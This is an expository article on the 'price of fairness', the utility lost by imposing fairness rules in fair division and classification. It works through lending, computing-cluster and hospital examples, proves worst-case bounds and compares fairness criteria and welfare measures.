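# The price of fairness for AI models that serve several groups

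## What the price of fairness is

The price of fairness is the share of total utility that a decision-maker gives up by treating groups fairly instead of maximising that total. Operations researchers and computer scientists devised the measure for problems in which several parties want the same resource, such as airport slots, bandwidth or land. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to classifiers, which sort people into a positive and a negative class, such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it".

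If a lender's credit score predicts repayment less well for one group than for another, the lender will tend to refuse more people in that group who would have repaid. A rule that corrects this will usually cost the lender some profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calculated this loss for a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which were less accurate for minority borrowers than for white ones. A lender using those scores would have lost between 7% and 30% of its maximum profit, depending on which of three common fairness rules it followed.

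Such gaps have persisted. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used score fits minority and low-income mortgage applicants 7% to 9% worse. They attributed this mainly to thin credit files, because training a separate model for each group barely helped. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, however, found that their machine-learning model beat a standard score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. Errors can also favour a disadvantaged group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 loans from an American online platform and found that its model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers.

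### Utility and its loss

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, started with a problem in air traffic. Researchers had long known how to compute schedules that minimise the total cost of delay, but hardly anyone had adopted them because some airlines would have ended up worse off than before. Bertsimas and his colleagues asked how much higher the total cost would be under a schedule that the airlines could accept as fair. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, first presented in 2009, independently asked the same question about dividing goods and chores.

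Utility is whatever the decision-maker counts as good for a group, put on a numerical scale: money, correct diagnoses, loans to people who repay. Every available decision rule gives each group some amount of it. With two groups, then, each rule is a point on a plane, and the utility set is the collection of all such points. The utilitarian optimum is the point with the largest sum. A fairness requirement either picks out one point or excludes some of them, in which case the decision-maker takes the best point that remains. The price of fairness is

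(best total − fair total) / best total,

which lies between 0 and 1 as long as no utility is negative.

Bertsimas and colleagues use that definition. Caragiannis and colleagues instead divide the best total by the fair total, as does *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026). The loss is 1 − 1/ratio, and the ratio is 1/(1 − loss). A ratio of 1.25 is therefore a loss of 20%, not 25%, and a ratio of 2 is a loss of 50%. If the ratio has no upper limit, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Bachmat and Livni Navon also use an additive price, the best total minus the fair total, which can't be converted without knowing the best total. A difference of 0.02 is a loss of 20% if the best total is 0.10, but 2.5% if it is 0.80. For burdens, such as chores or errors, Caragiannis and colleagues divide the fair total by the best total, so 1.25 means 25% more burden.

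Many reported losses from fairness are not prices in this sense. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. Reweighing the training data raised the ratio between the groups' approval rates to 0.85 but lowered AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks good borrowers above bad ones, by 1.1 points. To get a price of fairness, one would still have to convert that drop in AUC into a loss of profit or some other utility.

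### A theorem or a measurement

The "price of fairness" can mean the price in a single system, with its own applicants and its own rule, which is measured or computed from data. It can also mean the worst-case price, the largest price over all problems of a given kind, which has to be proved. Caragiannis and colleagues distinguish the two by defining the ratio for one instance and then taking the maximum over a class of instances. Other authors use the name less carefully, so a reader has to check the definition. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use it only for the worst case in a model of lending. They prove that, for a single round of decisions, this price approaches 100% as the permitted gap between the groups' average scores shrinks. The proof constructs particular populations in which the loss is that large, so it doesn't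 imply that lenders in general should expect such a loss.

A low worst-case price of fairness is more useful than a high one, because it guarantees a low price before anyone has seen any data. For example, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that when two players have the same maximum utility and the utility set meets certain conditions, putting the worst-off first never lowers total utility by more than a ninth. If the worst-case price is high, the actual price may still be low, so it has to be measured. The measurement applies to the population the data came from and may not hold for another.

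### Fairness as a division of resources

Fair division is the theory of sharing resources among people with claims on them, called players. Suppose a physics group and a biology group share a computing cluster. The physicists can use only the day hours. The biologists place 60% of their value on day hours and 40% on night hours. Each group values the whole cluster at 1, which is its maximum achievable utility, the most it could get if the cluster ran for it alone. The utilitarian optimum gives the physicists the day and the biologists the night, for a total utility of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

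Proportionality means that each of n players gets at least 1/n of what they think the whole is worth. The biologists get 0.4, which is less than the required half. Moving a sixth of the day hours to them raises their share to 0.5 and lowers the physicists' to 0.83. The total is then 1.33, and the price of fairness is 5%.

Envy-freeness means that nobody prefers another's share to their own. The optimum fails this test because the biologists value the day, which went to the other group, at 0.6 and their own share at only 0.4. When two players divide everything between them, envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent, because a player who values their own share at half or more must value the other share at half or less. With three or more players, envy-freeness is stricter.

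Equitability means that everyone gets the same utility from their own share. Here that takes three eighths of the day hours. Each group then has a utility of 0.625, for a total of 1.25, so the price of fairness is 11%.

Many divisions satisfy each of these requirements. Splitting every hour evenly satisfies all three but yields a total of only 1.0, a loss of 29%. Caragiannis and colleagues consider only the qualifying division with the highest total, so their price of fairness measures the loss the requirement makes unavoidable and excludes any further loss from choosing a worse division.

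Two further notions select an outcome directly. Proportional fairness, which is different from proportionality, maximises the product of utilities, so no move to another outcome can make the groups' percentage changes in utility add up to more than zero. The even split fails this test, because moving from it to 0.83 for the physicists and 0.5 for the biologists raises the physicists' utility by 67% and leaves the biologists' unchanged. That second outcome is the proportionally fair one, and it is also the best proportional division only because the example is so small. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the cluster it gives each group 0.625, as equitability does. The two differ when one group could gain without making another worse off, because only max-min fairness allows that gain. Bertsimas and colleagues trace proportional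 fairness to John Nash's work on bargaining, and max-min fairness to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the least well off.

Max-min fairness also depends on the units. Suppose the whole cluster is worth $300 to the physicists and $100 to the biologists, so the best total is $340. Max-min fairness on raw dollars gives each group $83 and lowers the total by 51%. Bertsimas and colleagues instead divide each group's utility by its maximum before applying max-min fairness, which gives the three-eighths split again and lowers the dollar total by 26%. Proportional fairness gives the same split in any units, but the percentage lost still depends on whether the total is measured in dollars or in shares of each group's maximum.

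### Fairness as equal rates

Machine-learning researchers mostly define fairness by comparing rates between groups. In lending, for example, a model gives each applicant a score that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that, for bail decisions, the best rule without fairness constraints applies one risk threshold to everybody, while rules that equalize rates generally need a different threshold for each group.

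Now suppose 1,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 500 in each group would repay. The base rate, the fraction of a group whose true label is positive, is 50% in both. The lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses one on each default. In group A the score separates people well: 500 have a 90% chance of repaying and 500 have a 10% chance. In group B, 200 have a 90% chance and 800 have a 40% chance. With no fairness rule, the lender approves only applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and earns 400 units from A and 160 from B.

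| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 500 | 200 | 560 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 500 | 500 | 500 | 11% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | 500 | 875 | 425 | 24% |
| Equalised odds | The same, and also the approval rate among people who would default | 200 | 200 | 320 | 43% |

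Under demographic parity, the lender must approve 300 of the 800 people in group B who share a score, so it chooses them by lot. A classifier that can decide by a weighted coin toss like this is called a randomised classifier. Equal opportunity costs the lender more, because reaching 270 more people in B who would repay means lending to 675 people at a loss. Equalised odds costs the most, because no threshold makes the score as accurate for B as it is for A, and the lender's best option is to refuse 300 good prospects in A, chosen by lot. This helps nobody in B, so it is an example of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone.

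How the fairness criteria rank by price depends on the example. If the lender's score predicts repayment perfectly, and 600 people in A and 400 in B would repay, approving exactly those people earns 1,000 units and satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds with no loss of profit. But demographic parity requires the lender to refuse good borrowers in A, approve bad ones in B, or do some of each, and each option loses 200 units. That is a price of 20%, or a ratio of 1.25. Real data usually have both unequal base rates and unequal accuracy. Using credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues found that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

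In all of these calculations, the lender can set a different threshold for each group. Coots and colleagues explain that American lenders leave race and gender out of their models to comply with fair-lending law. These lenders must therefore use a shared model, which applies one decision rule to all groups without using group membership. That restriction shrinks the utility set and can change both totals in the formula.

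A price of fairness is measured for one fairness rule at one level of strictness. The fairness–accuracy frontier shows the whole range of choices. It is the set of models that cannot become fairer without more error, or more accurate without more unfairness. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) place a model off the frontier if another has a lower error rate for both groups and a smaller gap between the two rates. Designers who minimise total error, the error of the worse-served group, or only the gap will generally pick different points on the frontier.

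### Whether the theorems carry over

The worst-case bounds apply to fair division problems, but most people who now need to know the price of fairness are working with classifiers. The bounds may not help them. Approving one applicant doesn't necessarily use up anything another could have had, and a shared model can't be divided up the way hours on a cluster can. Bertsimas and colleagues also didn't prove their bounds for equal approval rates.

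On the other hand, those proofs are not specific to cake or bandwidth. They require a utility set that is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable points is also achievable. A lender can often make the set convex by choosing at random between two rules. Bachmat and Livni Navon go further and treat each group as a player competing for a limited number of places. They find a bound on the price of an adapted form of proportional fairness, but no bound for equal opportunity. Jabbari and Wang, who use a lending model in which places are not scarce, describe their work as distinct from fair division. So for which classifiers and fairness rules, if any, does a theorem about dividing resources hold?

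## The bounds proved in fair division

Whether a theorem about dividing resources covers a classifier depends on what the theorem assumes. The best-known bounds on the price of fairness come from Bertsimas and colleagues, and they hold for any number of players n, from two upwards, on two conditions. The utility set must be convex and compact, which means closed and bounded. All players must also have the same maximum achievable utility, and it must be greater than zero. The price of proportional fairness is then at most

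1 − (2√n − 1)/n,

and the price of max-min fairness is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Players | Limit for proportional fairness | Limit for max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 16 | 56% | 78% |

These limits depend only on the number of players, n. Both approach 100% as n grows, but the limit for max-min fairness rises much faster. With 100 players, proportional fairness always preserves at least 19% of the best total, while max-min fairness can preserve as little as 4%.

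An ordinary problem can come near the limits. The physicists and biologists who share a computing cluster lose 4.8% under proportional fairness and 10.7% under max-min fairness. If the biologists placed 50% of their value on day hours instead of 60%, the loss under max-min fairness would be exactly a ninth, the limit for two players.

### The proof for proportional fairness

Scale the utilities so that every player's maximum is 1, and let f₁, …, fₙ be the players' utilities at the proportionally fair point. By definition, no move from there to another achievable point u brings a positive sum of percentage gains:

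(u₁ − f₁)/f₁ + … + (uₙ − fₙ)/fₙ ≤ 0.

This is also the first-order condition for maximising the product of the utilities. Now give each player j a weight wⱼ = 1/(n fⱼ), so that players with little utility at the fair point have large weights. The condition becomes

w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ 1.

With two players, this inequality means that the whole utility set lies on one side of a straight line that touches it at the fair point. With more players, the line becomes a flat surface called a supporting hyperplane.

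Every weight is at least 1/n because no utility exceeds 1. No weight exceeds 1, because each player j can reach a utility of 1 at some point of the set, and the inequality must hold there too. This upper bound on the weights means that fⱼ is at least 1/n, so proportional fairness guarantees every player at least 1/n of their maximum.

The next step replaces the utility set with a larger and simpler one, which contains every point that satisfies the inequality and gives each player between 0 and 1. The best total in the larger set is at least as high as in the original set, so the replacement can only overstate the loss. Finding the best total in the larger set is a knapsack problem with divisible items. There are n items, each worth 1, with weights w₁ to wₙ, and a bag that holds a weight of 1. The best packing takes the lightest items first and cuts the last one to fit. If the bag then holds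 y items, counting the fraction, the best total in the original set is at most y.

It remains to show that the fair total can't be too small. Player j's fair utility is 1/(n wⱼ), so the fair total is the sum of the reciprocals of the weights, divided by n. The y items in the bag weigh 1 together, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their reciprocals add up to at least y². The n − y items outside weigh at most 1 each, so their reciprocals add up to at least n − y. Therefore

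fair total / best total ≥ (y² + n − y)/(n y) = (y + n/y − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is smallest when y = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n. Subtracting that from 1 gives the bound.

The proof also identifies the worst case, in which the utilitarian optimum satisfies √n players completely and gives the others nothing. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed such a case from a communication network. In its smallest version, two links of capacity 1 carry four data flows. Two short flows use one link each, and two long flows each use both links. Total throughput is highest, at 2, when the short flows get all the capacity. Proportional fairness gives each short flow 1/2 and each long flow 1/4, for a total of 1.5, a loss of 25%.

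A similar argument proves the bound for max-min fairness. Let φ be the highest utility that all players can have at once. The fair total is at least nφ. Taking a supporting hyperplane at the point where everyone has φ and applying the same knapsack argument shows that the best total is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. The ratio of the first bound to the second is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

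### What each assumption does

Compactness ensures that a best total and a fair point exist. It holds when the utilities are continuous and bounded and the set of possible allocations is closed and bounded.

Convexity keeps the whole utility set on one side of the hyperplane. Without it, the price of fairness can approach 100% with only two players. Suppose a decision-maker can either give the whole resource to one player, which produces utilities of 1 and 0, or split it, which gives each player a tiny utility ε. Max-min fairness and maximising the product of utilities both require the split, which reduces the total from 1 to 2ε. If the decision-maker may toss a coin for the whole resource, each player has an expected utility of 1/2 and the expected total stays at 1.

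Lotteries of this kind make a utility set convex if the players judge them by expected utility. A finely divisible resource does too, if its marginal returns never increase. Whether the decision rules available to a classifier form a convex set needs a separate test.

The assumption of equal maximum utilities matters because the price of fairness is a share of total utility, and that total depends on the units used for each player's utility. When the cluster was worth $300 to the physicists and $100 to the biologists, applying max-min fairness after dividing each group's utility by its maximum reduced the dollar total by 26%, well above the 11% limit for equal maxima.

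Bertsimas and colleagues therefore proved a second pair of bounds. For max-min fairness, the share of the total that is certain to survive, 4n/(n + 1)², shrinks in proportion to the average maximum divided by the largest one. For proportional fairness the bound is

1 − [(2√n − 1)/n] × (smallest maximum / largest maximum) − 1/n + (smallest maximum / sum of maxima).

For the cluster in dollars, these formulas allow losses of up to 41% under max-min fairness and 45% under proportional fairness.

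### Tight bounds

A bound is tight if some problem attains it. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that their max-min bound for equal maxima is tight for every n, but they proved this for their proportional fairness bound only when √n is a whole number. The manuscript *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), retitled *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* in a 2025 version, settled the remaining cases.

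For two players with equal maxima, the true limit under proportional fairness is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, instead of 8.6%. For three or more players, let k be √n rounded down. The limit is then

1 − (k − 1)/n − 1/k, if n is at most k(k + 1), and

1 − k/n − 1/(k + 1), if n is larger.

With six players, the bound is 33.3%, compared with 35.0% under the older formula. The older figure is higher because of the player whose item must be cut to fit the bag. The 2011 proof in effect gives that player a low weight for the part inside the bag and a high weight for the part outside, although each player has only one weight. If √n is a whole number, nothing is cut in the worst case and the two formulas give the same bound. The computing cluster reaches the 6.7% bound if the biologists place about 73% of their value on day hours.

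Unequal maxima make a larger difference. Number the players so that their maxima run from the largest, L₁, to the smallest, Lₙ. For proportional fairness the tight bound is usually

1 − [(√L₁ + … + √L_ℓ)² + L_{ℓ+1} + … + Lₙ] / [n(L₁ + … + L_ℓ)],

where ℓ is whichever number from 1 to n − 1 makes the result largest. There is one complication. If L₂ times the sum of all the maxima exceeds L₁², one must also calculate

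1 − [√(L₂² + 2L₁L₂ + (L₁ + L₂)(L₃ + … + Lₙ)) + √(L₁L₂)]² / [n(L₁ + L₂)²]

and take the larger of the two values.

For max-min fairness, write S_ℓ for the sum of the ℓ largest maxima, and look for the largest ℓ at which S_ℓ is more than (n − ℓ − 1)L_{ℓ+1} but no more than (n − ℓ + 1)L_{ℓ+1}. The bound is

1 − 4L_{ℓ+1}Sₙ / [S_ℓ + (n − ℓ + 1)L_{ℓ+1}]².

If no ℓ qualifies, the bound is 1 − Sₙ/[(n − ℓ + 1)S_ℓ], where ℓ is the smallest index at which S_ℓ exceeds (n − ℓ + 1)L_{ℓ+1}.

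For maxima of $300 and $100, both rules have a tight limit of 33%. They reach it when every hour on a machine is worth three times as much to one group as to the other. Both rules then split the hours evenly, so the total is $150 + $50 = $200 instead of the possible $300.

As the maxima become more unequal, the tight bounds rise towards 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two players, and never exceed it. As in the proof above, both rules guarantee every player at least 1/n of their maximum, so the fair total is at least 1/n of the sum of the maxima, and the best total is at most that sum. The price approaches this limit when the players compete for the same resource and one player's maximum is much larger than all the others. An even split then gives only 1/n of the resource to the one player whose utility significantly affects the total.

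The older formulas can exceed this ceiling. With nine players, the formula for max-min fairness gives values as high as 96%, although the true limit is 89%. The older formulas also rise too much when one player's maximum is small. For nine players with equal maxima, the limit under proportional fairness is 44%. If one player's maximum shrinks towards zero, the 2011 bound doubles to 89%, while the tight bound rises only to 48%. The newer formula is therefore the better choice for anyone who serves eight large groups and one tiny one.

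### Separate items

Many resources come as separate items, such as houses, machines or places on a course. If nobody can share an item and lotteries are not allowed, the utility set consists of separate points, so the theorem of Bertsimas and colleagues doesn't apply. Caragiannis and colleagues proved the first bounds for this case. They assumed that a player's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, and that each player values all the items together at 1.

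When items can't be split, a fair division may not exist. If two players want the only item, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2023) point out in *Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores* that even deciding whether an envy-free division exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Caragiannis and colleagues left out the problems that have no fair division. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) objected in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* that the resulting prices ignore common situations and are hard to compare. The price of envy-freeness isn't guaranteed to be at least as high as the price of proportionality, even though every envy-free division is also proportional. This is because the problem that gives proportionality its highest price has no envy-free division, so it is left out of the price of envy-freeness.

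Bei and colleagues studied fairness requirements that can always be met. The main one is envy-freeness up to one item, which requires that any envy disappear when one item is removed from the envied bundle. They showed that its worst-case price lies between order √n and order n. Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020) then proved in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* that the price is of order √n.

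Each worst-case price in the table is the best total divided by the fair total. "Order √n" means that this ratio grows roughly in proportion to √n.

| Requirement | Finely divisible resource | Separate items |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | order √n | n − 1 + 1/n |
| Envy-freeness | order √n | order n |
| Envy-freeness up to one item | not needed | order √n |
| Equitability | order n | between n − 1 and 3n, for equality up to one item |

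For nine players, the ratio for proportionality with separate items is 8.1, which is a loss of 88%.

A small example from Bei and colleagues, here with rounded numbers, shows where the loss comes from. The physicists and the biologists now have to divide three whole machines.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to physicists | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Value to biologists | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

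The best total is 1.32, with A going to the physicists and both B and C to the biologists. The physicists would still envy the biologists if one of the biologists' machines were removed, because the other is worth 0.34 to them and their own only 0.32. So B and C have to go to different groups. The physicists then have 0.66 and the biologists 0.50, for a total of 1.16 and a loss of 12%. If the groups could share machine time, the physicists would need only 53% of machine B to be free of envy. The total would be 1.235, and the loss about 6%. About half of the loss therefore arises because the machines can't be divided.

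No two-player problem of this kind can have a much larger loss, since Bei and colleagues proved that the worst-case price of envy-freeness up to one item is between 12.5% and 13.4% for two players. With many players the worst-case loss is far higher, for the same reason as in the communication network. Suppose 16 players divide 16 items. Four specialists each value a different set of four items at 1/4 apiece and everything else at nothing, while the other 12 players, the generalists, value every item at 1/16. The best total is 4, which requires giving each specialist the four items they value. But if a generalist gets nothing, someone else must hold at least two items, and the generalist will envy that person even after one item is removed. Every generalist must therefore get at least one item, which leaves at most four for the specialists. The total is then at most 4 × 1/4 + 12 × 1/16 =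 1.75, a loss of 56%.

Barman and colleagues used two algorithms to show that the ratio never grows faster than √n. The first always finds a division that is envy-free up to one item and has a total of at least 1/2, which is enough when the best total is at most a few times √n. When the best total is higher, the second algorithm starts from a division with at least half that total. It arranges the items in a line with each bundle kept together, gives each player their favourite item from their own bundle, and then extends the bundles along the line while keeping the division envy-free up to one item. The resulting total is at least (best total − 2√n)/(12√n).

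This result depends on scaling the players' values so that each player values the whole collection equally. Without that scaling, the ratio can grow in proportion to n. For equality up to one item, it can grow without limit even with two players. *The Price of Equity with Binary Valuations and Few Agent Types* (Bhaskar, Sethia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with k items, where one player values only the first item, at 1, and the other values every item at 1. The best total is k. But the first player can get at most 1, which limits the second to 2, so the fair total is 3 however large k is.

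Bei and colleagues also studied the two rules for which Bertsimas and colleagues had found bounds. With two players whose maxima are equal, the limit for maximising the product rises from 6.7% for a divisible resource to between 15% and 20% for separate items. For max-min fairness it rises from 11% to 33%. With many players, the ratio for maximising the product is of order n instead of √n, so this rule loses its advantage over max-min fairness. *The Cost of EFX* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2026) examines a stricter version of envy-freeness, which requires that envy disappear whichever item is removed, not just when a well-chosen one is. It shows that the price of this version can also grow in proportion to n, even when there are at most three more items than players.

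All these figures assume that the decision-maker picks the best division that meets the requirement. Software that guarantees only a fair division may pick a much worse one, so Bei and colleagues also calculated the ratio for the worst qualifying division. The ratio has no limit for envy-freeness up to one item. If the players take turns choosing their favourite remaining item, which always produces such a division, the ratio can reach n². It stays at order n for maximising the product and for max-min fairness. These two rules therefore better protect a user who can't control which fair division the software returns.

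### Burdens and mixed collections

For chores, envy-freeness up to one item means that a person's envy disappears if one chore is taken off their own list. Teh (2026) reports in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* that the worst-case price of this requirement is 5/4 for two people, or 25% more burden than necessary. With three or more people, the price is unbounded.

An example with three flatmates makes this plausible. Each puts the total burden of four chores at 1. Carla puts washing up, vacuuming and laundry at 0.01 each and walking the dog at 0.97. The other two don't mind walking the dog at all and put each of the other chores at 1/3. The total burden is smallest, at 0.03, if Carla does the three household chores and one of the others walks the dog. But the third flatmate then does nothing, and Carla would envy that person even after dropping a chore. One household chore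 therefore has to go to a flatmate who puts it at 1/3, which raises the total burden to about 0.35, nearly 12 times the minimum. If Carla minded the household chores even less, the minimum would be closer to zero, so the ratio can grow without limit.

Teh proved in September 2026 that the price has no limit for collections that contain both goods and burdens, even with two players. This holds even when the players agree on which items are good and which are bad, value the whole collection at 1, and value each item at 1/3, 2/3, −1/3 or −2/3. In the kth problem of Teh's series, the best total is (k + 4)/3, while the best total from a division that is envy-free up to one item stays at 5/3, which is a loss of 90% when k = 46.

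The usual scaling sets each player's value for the whole set of items at 1. This caps a player's utility at 1 if all the items are good, but if some are burdens, a player can take good items and leave bad ones to the other, so their utility can be far above 1. The fair division is also efficient in the ordinary sense, since no other division, even one that splits items, would make one player better off without hurting the other.

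### Few types of player

Most of these bounds get worse as the number of players grows, which would make them useless for a service with a million users. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that in some cases the bound depends instead on the number of types of player, where players of the same type have identical wishes. They studied equality up to one item, which they call equity, for players who value each item at 1 if they want it and 0 if they don't, and who all want the same number of items. With r types, the worst-case ratio is between r − 1 and r, however many players there are.

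Suppose that 101 players all want the same 100 items, and two further players want 100 items each that nobody else wants. There are then three types of player, and the best total is 300. But one of the 101 players must get nothing, so equality up to one item allows nobody more than one useful item. The total falls to 102, a loss of 66%. The general bounds for equality up to one item, which depend on the number of players, would allow a loss of at least 99% for 103 players.

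Fairness causes no loss in this setting if every item also has the same number of players who want it. The loss in the example arises because some items have 101 players who want them and the others have only one each.

But the result holds only when an item's value to a player doesn't depend on what else the player has. Bhaskar and colleagues showed that if an item can lose its value to a player who already holds others, the ratio can be n/6 or more, even with only two types. So a large population made up of a few groups doesn't necessarily have a price of fairness as low as that of a problem with a few players.

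### Typical losses

Every bound so far is for the worst case. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, instead studied random utilities, where each player's utility for each item is an independent draw from the same distribution. They proved that the price of max-min fairness then tends to zero in two situations.

In one setting, the number of players is fixed and the number of items grows. The utilities need only have a finite mean and variance. Total utility is highest when each item goes to the player who values it most. Since the players are statistically alike, each receives about the same number of items, with about the same average value. The utilitarian optimum therefore gives the players almost equal utility, so max-min fairness requires little change to the allocation.

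In the other situation, the number of players N grows while the number of items per player stays fixed. One unlucky player could then lower the minimum. Glazner and Leshem used a classic theorem on random graphs to show that, with one item each, everyone can almost certainly be given an item from about the top (ln N)/N of the distribution. In the utilitarian optimum, players get items from about the top 1/N. The price of fairness vanishes if the values at these two cutoffs become nearly equal as N grows, which happens when utilities have an upper limit or when very high values are rare enough. The proof doesn't cover heavy-tailed distributions, where a few items are worth far more than the rest.

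The convergence can be very slow. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, the two values are ln N − ln ln N and ln N. The first is 72% of the second for a thousand players and only 81% for a million, so the argument allows a substantial loss at any realistic size. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is above 99% for a thousand players. Glazner and Leshem's simulations track the utility of the worst-off player, not the price of fairness, so they don't show how fast the price falls.

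A more serious limitation is that the model makes all players alike. All the worst cases above depend on systematic differences, such as a few specialists among many generalists, or one player whose maximum is far larger than the others'. Independent draws from one distribution almost rule out such differences. Groups that differ systematically in how much they can gain are closer to the worst cases than to this model.

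The computing cluster example allows a rough comparison of average and worst-case losses when two players differ. Suppose the biologists' value for day hours is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% of their total. The average loss is then 2.3% under proportional fairness, about a third of its 6.7% limit, and 7.6% under max-min fairness, about two thirds of its 11% limit. The worst case is therefore a usable estimate for two players with equal maxima, because even the limit is small. With many players or very unequal maxima, the limit approaches 100%, and the actual loss may be anywhere below it. For instance, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites research on kidney exchange that found only a small price of fairness in the standard model.

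## Choosing whose utility to count and what to compare with

Fair-division theorems take the players and their utilities as given. Measuring the price of fairness for a classifier requires choosing both, along with what counts as zero utility and which model to compare the fair one with. These choices can change the price, expressed as a percentage, as much as the fairness rule does.

### Individuals or groups

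In fair division, the players are usually the individuals who receive something. Treating individuals as the players can give extreme results for classifiers. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah point out in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* that if everybody wants a loan, a lender can satisfy envy-freeness between individuals only by approving everyone, refusing everyone or giving everyone the same chance. The lender with 1,000 applicants in each of groups A and B would then earn nothing on average, because gains from repaid loans and losses from defaults cancel out, so the price of fairness is 100%.

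Hossain and colleagues therefore compare group averages. Their "group equitability" requires every group to have the same average utility. If utility means getting a loan, this is demographic parity, which costs the same lender only 11%.

When the players are groups, someone still has to decide whether a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Model X correctly diagnoses 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while model Y correctly diagnoses 40% of the majority and 80% of the minority. The hospital must use a shared model, but it may choose between X and Y by a weighted coin toss for each patient.

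| Players and their utility | Proportional fairness | Price | Max-min fairness | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, share of correct diagnoses | X and Y equally often | 0% | X and Y equally often | 0% |
| Two groups, number of correct diagnoses | X and Y equally often | 21% | Always Y | 42% |
| 1,000 patients, chance of a correct diagnosis | Always X | 0% | X and Y equally often | 21% |

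If the two groups' shares count equally, every mixture of X and Y has the same total, so the price of fairness is zero. If the groups are weighted by size, the total is the number of correct diagnoses. Model X then yields 760 and the even mixture 600, a loss of 21%. The proportionally fair point does not change, because the weights multiply every product of utilities by the same number. But the maximum utilities are now 720 and 80, so the 6.7% limit for two players with equal maxima no longer applies. The tight formula for these maxima gives a limit of 44%.

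Max-min fairness on the weighted totals is a bad rule here. The minority's total is always lower, at most 80 correct diagnoses against at least 360 for the majority, so the rule makes the minority's total as high as possible merely because the group is small.

Making each patient a player has the opposite effect on proportional fairness. The product now contains 900 factors for the majority and 100 for the minority, so the hospital uses X for everyone. Utility here is each patient's chance of a correct diagnosis. If it were instead 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, a single error would make the product zero, and proportional fairness could not rank imperfect models.

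### Profit, accuracy or welfare

A fairness rule that costs the lender money may benefit the applicants, or it may benefit nobody. The next table is based on the lender's most profitable decisions under each rule. The last column uses a scale from *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which gives a person 0 for an undeserved refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 1.5 for an undeserved approval.

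| Rule | Profit | Correct decisions | Loans | Benefit to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 1,560 | 700 | 1,665 |
| Demographic parity | 500 (−11%) | 1,500 (−4%) | 1,000 (+43%) | 1,875 (+13%) |
| Equal opportunity | 425 (−24%) | 1,425 (−9%) | 1,375 (+96%) | 2,138 (+28%) |
| Equalised odds | 320 (−43%) | 1,320 (−15%) | 400 (−43%) | 1,380 (−17%) |

In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) objected that researchers compared fairness rules only by the loss in accuracy or in the deployer's utility, which reduces the interests of many people to a single number. The table supports their objection, because profit and accuracy fall under all three rules, while the number of loans rises under demographic parity and equal opportunity and falls under equalised odds. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) measured a group's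 welfare by the share of its members who receive the positive decision, and proved that a stricter fairness rule can leave both groups worse off.

They also argued that minimising error already involves a judgement about whose welfare matters. Any set of decisions is the best available under some weighting of people's utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to what they gain. Suppose two applicants have the same score, and a loan would add four units of well-being for the poorer one but only one unit for the richer. A classifier that treats them alike implicitly gives each unit of the richer applicant's well-being four times the weight of the poorer applicant's. But because such weights exist for any decisions, their existence is not evidence of whether the decisions are fair. The sizes of the weights may be, but they depend on assumptions about how much a loan is worth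 to each person.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) shows that maximising accuracy is a way of maximising welfare that assumes everyone gains one unit from a correct decision about them and that all these units count equally. That may be reasonable for patients who want a correct diagnosis, but it is less so for an applicant who wants a loan they would default on. In the paper's example of a school that uses a model to choose which students get help with a final exam, accuracy reflects how often help leads to a pass, but not how much a pass is worth to each student.

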